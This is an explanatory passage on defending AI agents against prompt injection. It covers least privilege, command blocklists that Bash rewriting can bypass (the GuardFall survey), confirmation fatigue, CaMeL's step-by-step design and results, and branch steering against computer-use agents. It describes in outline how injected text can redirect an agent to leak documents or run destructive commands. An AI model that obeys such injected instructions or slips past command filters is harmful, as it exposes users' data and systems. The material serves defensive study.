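Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. An agent that summarises documents, for example, doesn't need permission to send email. If it lacks that permission, an attacker who takes control of it through an injection can't use it to email the documents to anyone.

Some developers check the agent's commands instead. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes a survey by Adversa AI of agents that write code or operate computers. Many of these agents compare each command with a list of forbidden strings before passing it to Bash, a program that runs typed commands. But Bash interprets and rewrites a command before running it, so a command that passes the filter can become destructive.

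Adversa named this weakness GuardFall and found it in 10 of the 11 agents. It could expose the keys to servers and cloud accounts. Some agents' filters split commands into their parts, which stopped more attacks but not every class. Only Continue, which evaluates commands in several ways, blocked everything Adversa tried.

Continue's result shows that a command filter can be much better than a list of strings, though an attacker may still find a form that Adversa didn't test. Least privilege limits what a command can do if it gets past the filter. For example, if the agent runs in an isolated environment without keys, the command can't steal any. But the agent also can't do jobs that require keys, such as installing a new version of a program on a company's servers.

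A developer can keep such jobs possible by requiring a person to confirm risky actions. This works only if people read what they are confirming, and someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may approve the next one without looking. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use automatic review, in which a separate check evaluates actions that need extra permission before they run. People then have fewer actions to confirm, but the automatic check can also make mistakes.

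### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL is a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, using two language models and a conventional program that controls both. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, present it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

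1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. This model never reads the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the notes.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no access to tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it send or delete anything.
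4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the recipient isn't allowed to read the document, it stops or asks the user.

The labels are necessary because the attacker can still influence the data. An injection in the notes might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then try to send the right document to the wrong person, but the policy check would stop it.

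Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, banks, travel services and chat systems where testers can insert prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

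CaMeL's guarantee holds even if an injection completely fools the quarantined model. This is a major advantage over the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, because most of those defences depended on a model or detector handling hostile text correctly. But the guarantee is only as good as CaMeL's policies. A policy that lets anyone in the company read a document won't stop an injection from sending it to the wrong colleague.

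CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of an answer. If a web page contains a false claim or an instruction to praise a hotel, the quarantined model may repeat the claim or praise the hotel in its summary, because writing a summary requires no forbidden action. Some legitimate tasks also don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the privileged model can't plan the work because it isn't allowed to read the list.

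### Later designs

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, since it normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026), a trusted model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen, so injected text can't add a step to it.

An attacker can still change the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch, for instance by making one button look like another. The researchers call this branch steering and found that stopping it requires further measures. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, their design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. CaMeL kept about 92% of its undefended score on AgentDojo (77/84), so isolation appears to reduce performance much more when an agent has to respond to a changing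 screen, although the tests aren't directly comparable.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI announced in February 2026, is a simpler restriction. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request can carry a user's data to an attacker's server. It also turns off some tools that OpenAI can't make safe enough. People at high risk of attack may accept these limits, but people who need current information, such as today's train times, probably won't.

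### When the user is the attacker

Permission limits protect a user from other people's text. They do little when the user is the attacker, because the user decides what the agent may reach and answers its requests for confirmation. CaMeL is designed to treat the user's request as trusted. If the Amazon researchers had sent "fix this code" through it, the privileged model would have planned the repair, and no policy about private data would have blocked it.

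Isolation doesn't prevent this kind of misuse either. A developer can keep the model from attacking anyone directly by running it without internet access. But the attacker often wants the answer itself, such as the location of a flaw or a working exploit, and can copy it and use it elsewhere.

To restrict a hostile user, the developer has to control the product as well as the agent's permissions. Claude Security, for example, returns only certain outputs. Anthropic applies a similar rule to approved companies that build defensive products on its models. Their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products restricted this way lose the flexibility that makes a general coding assistant useful.
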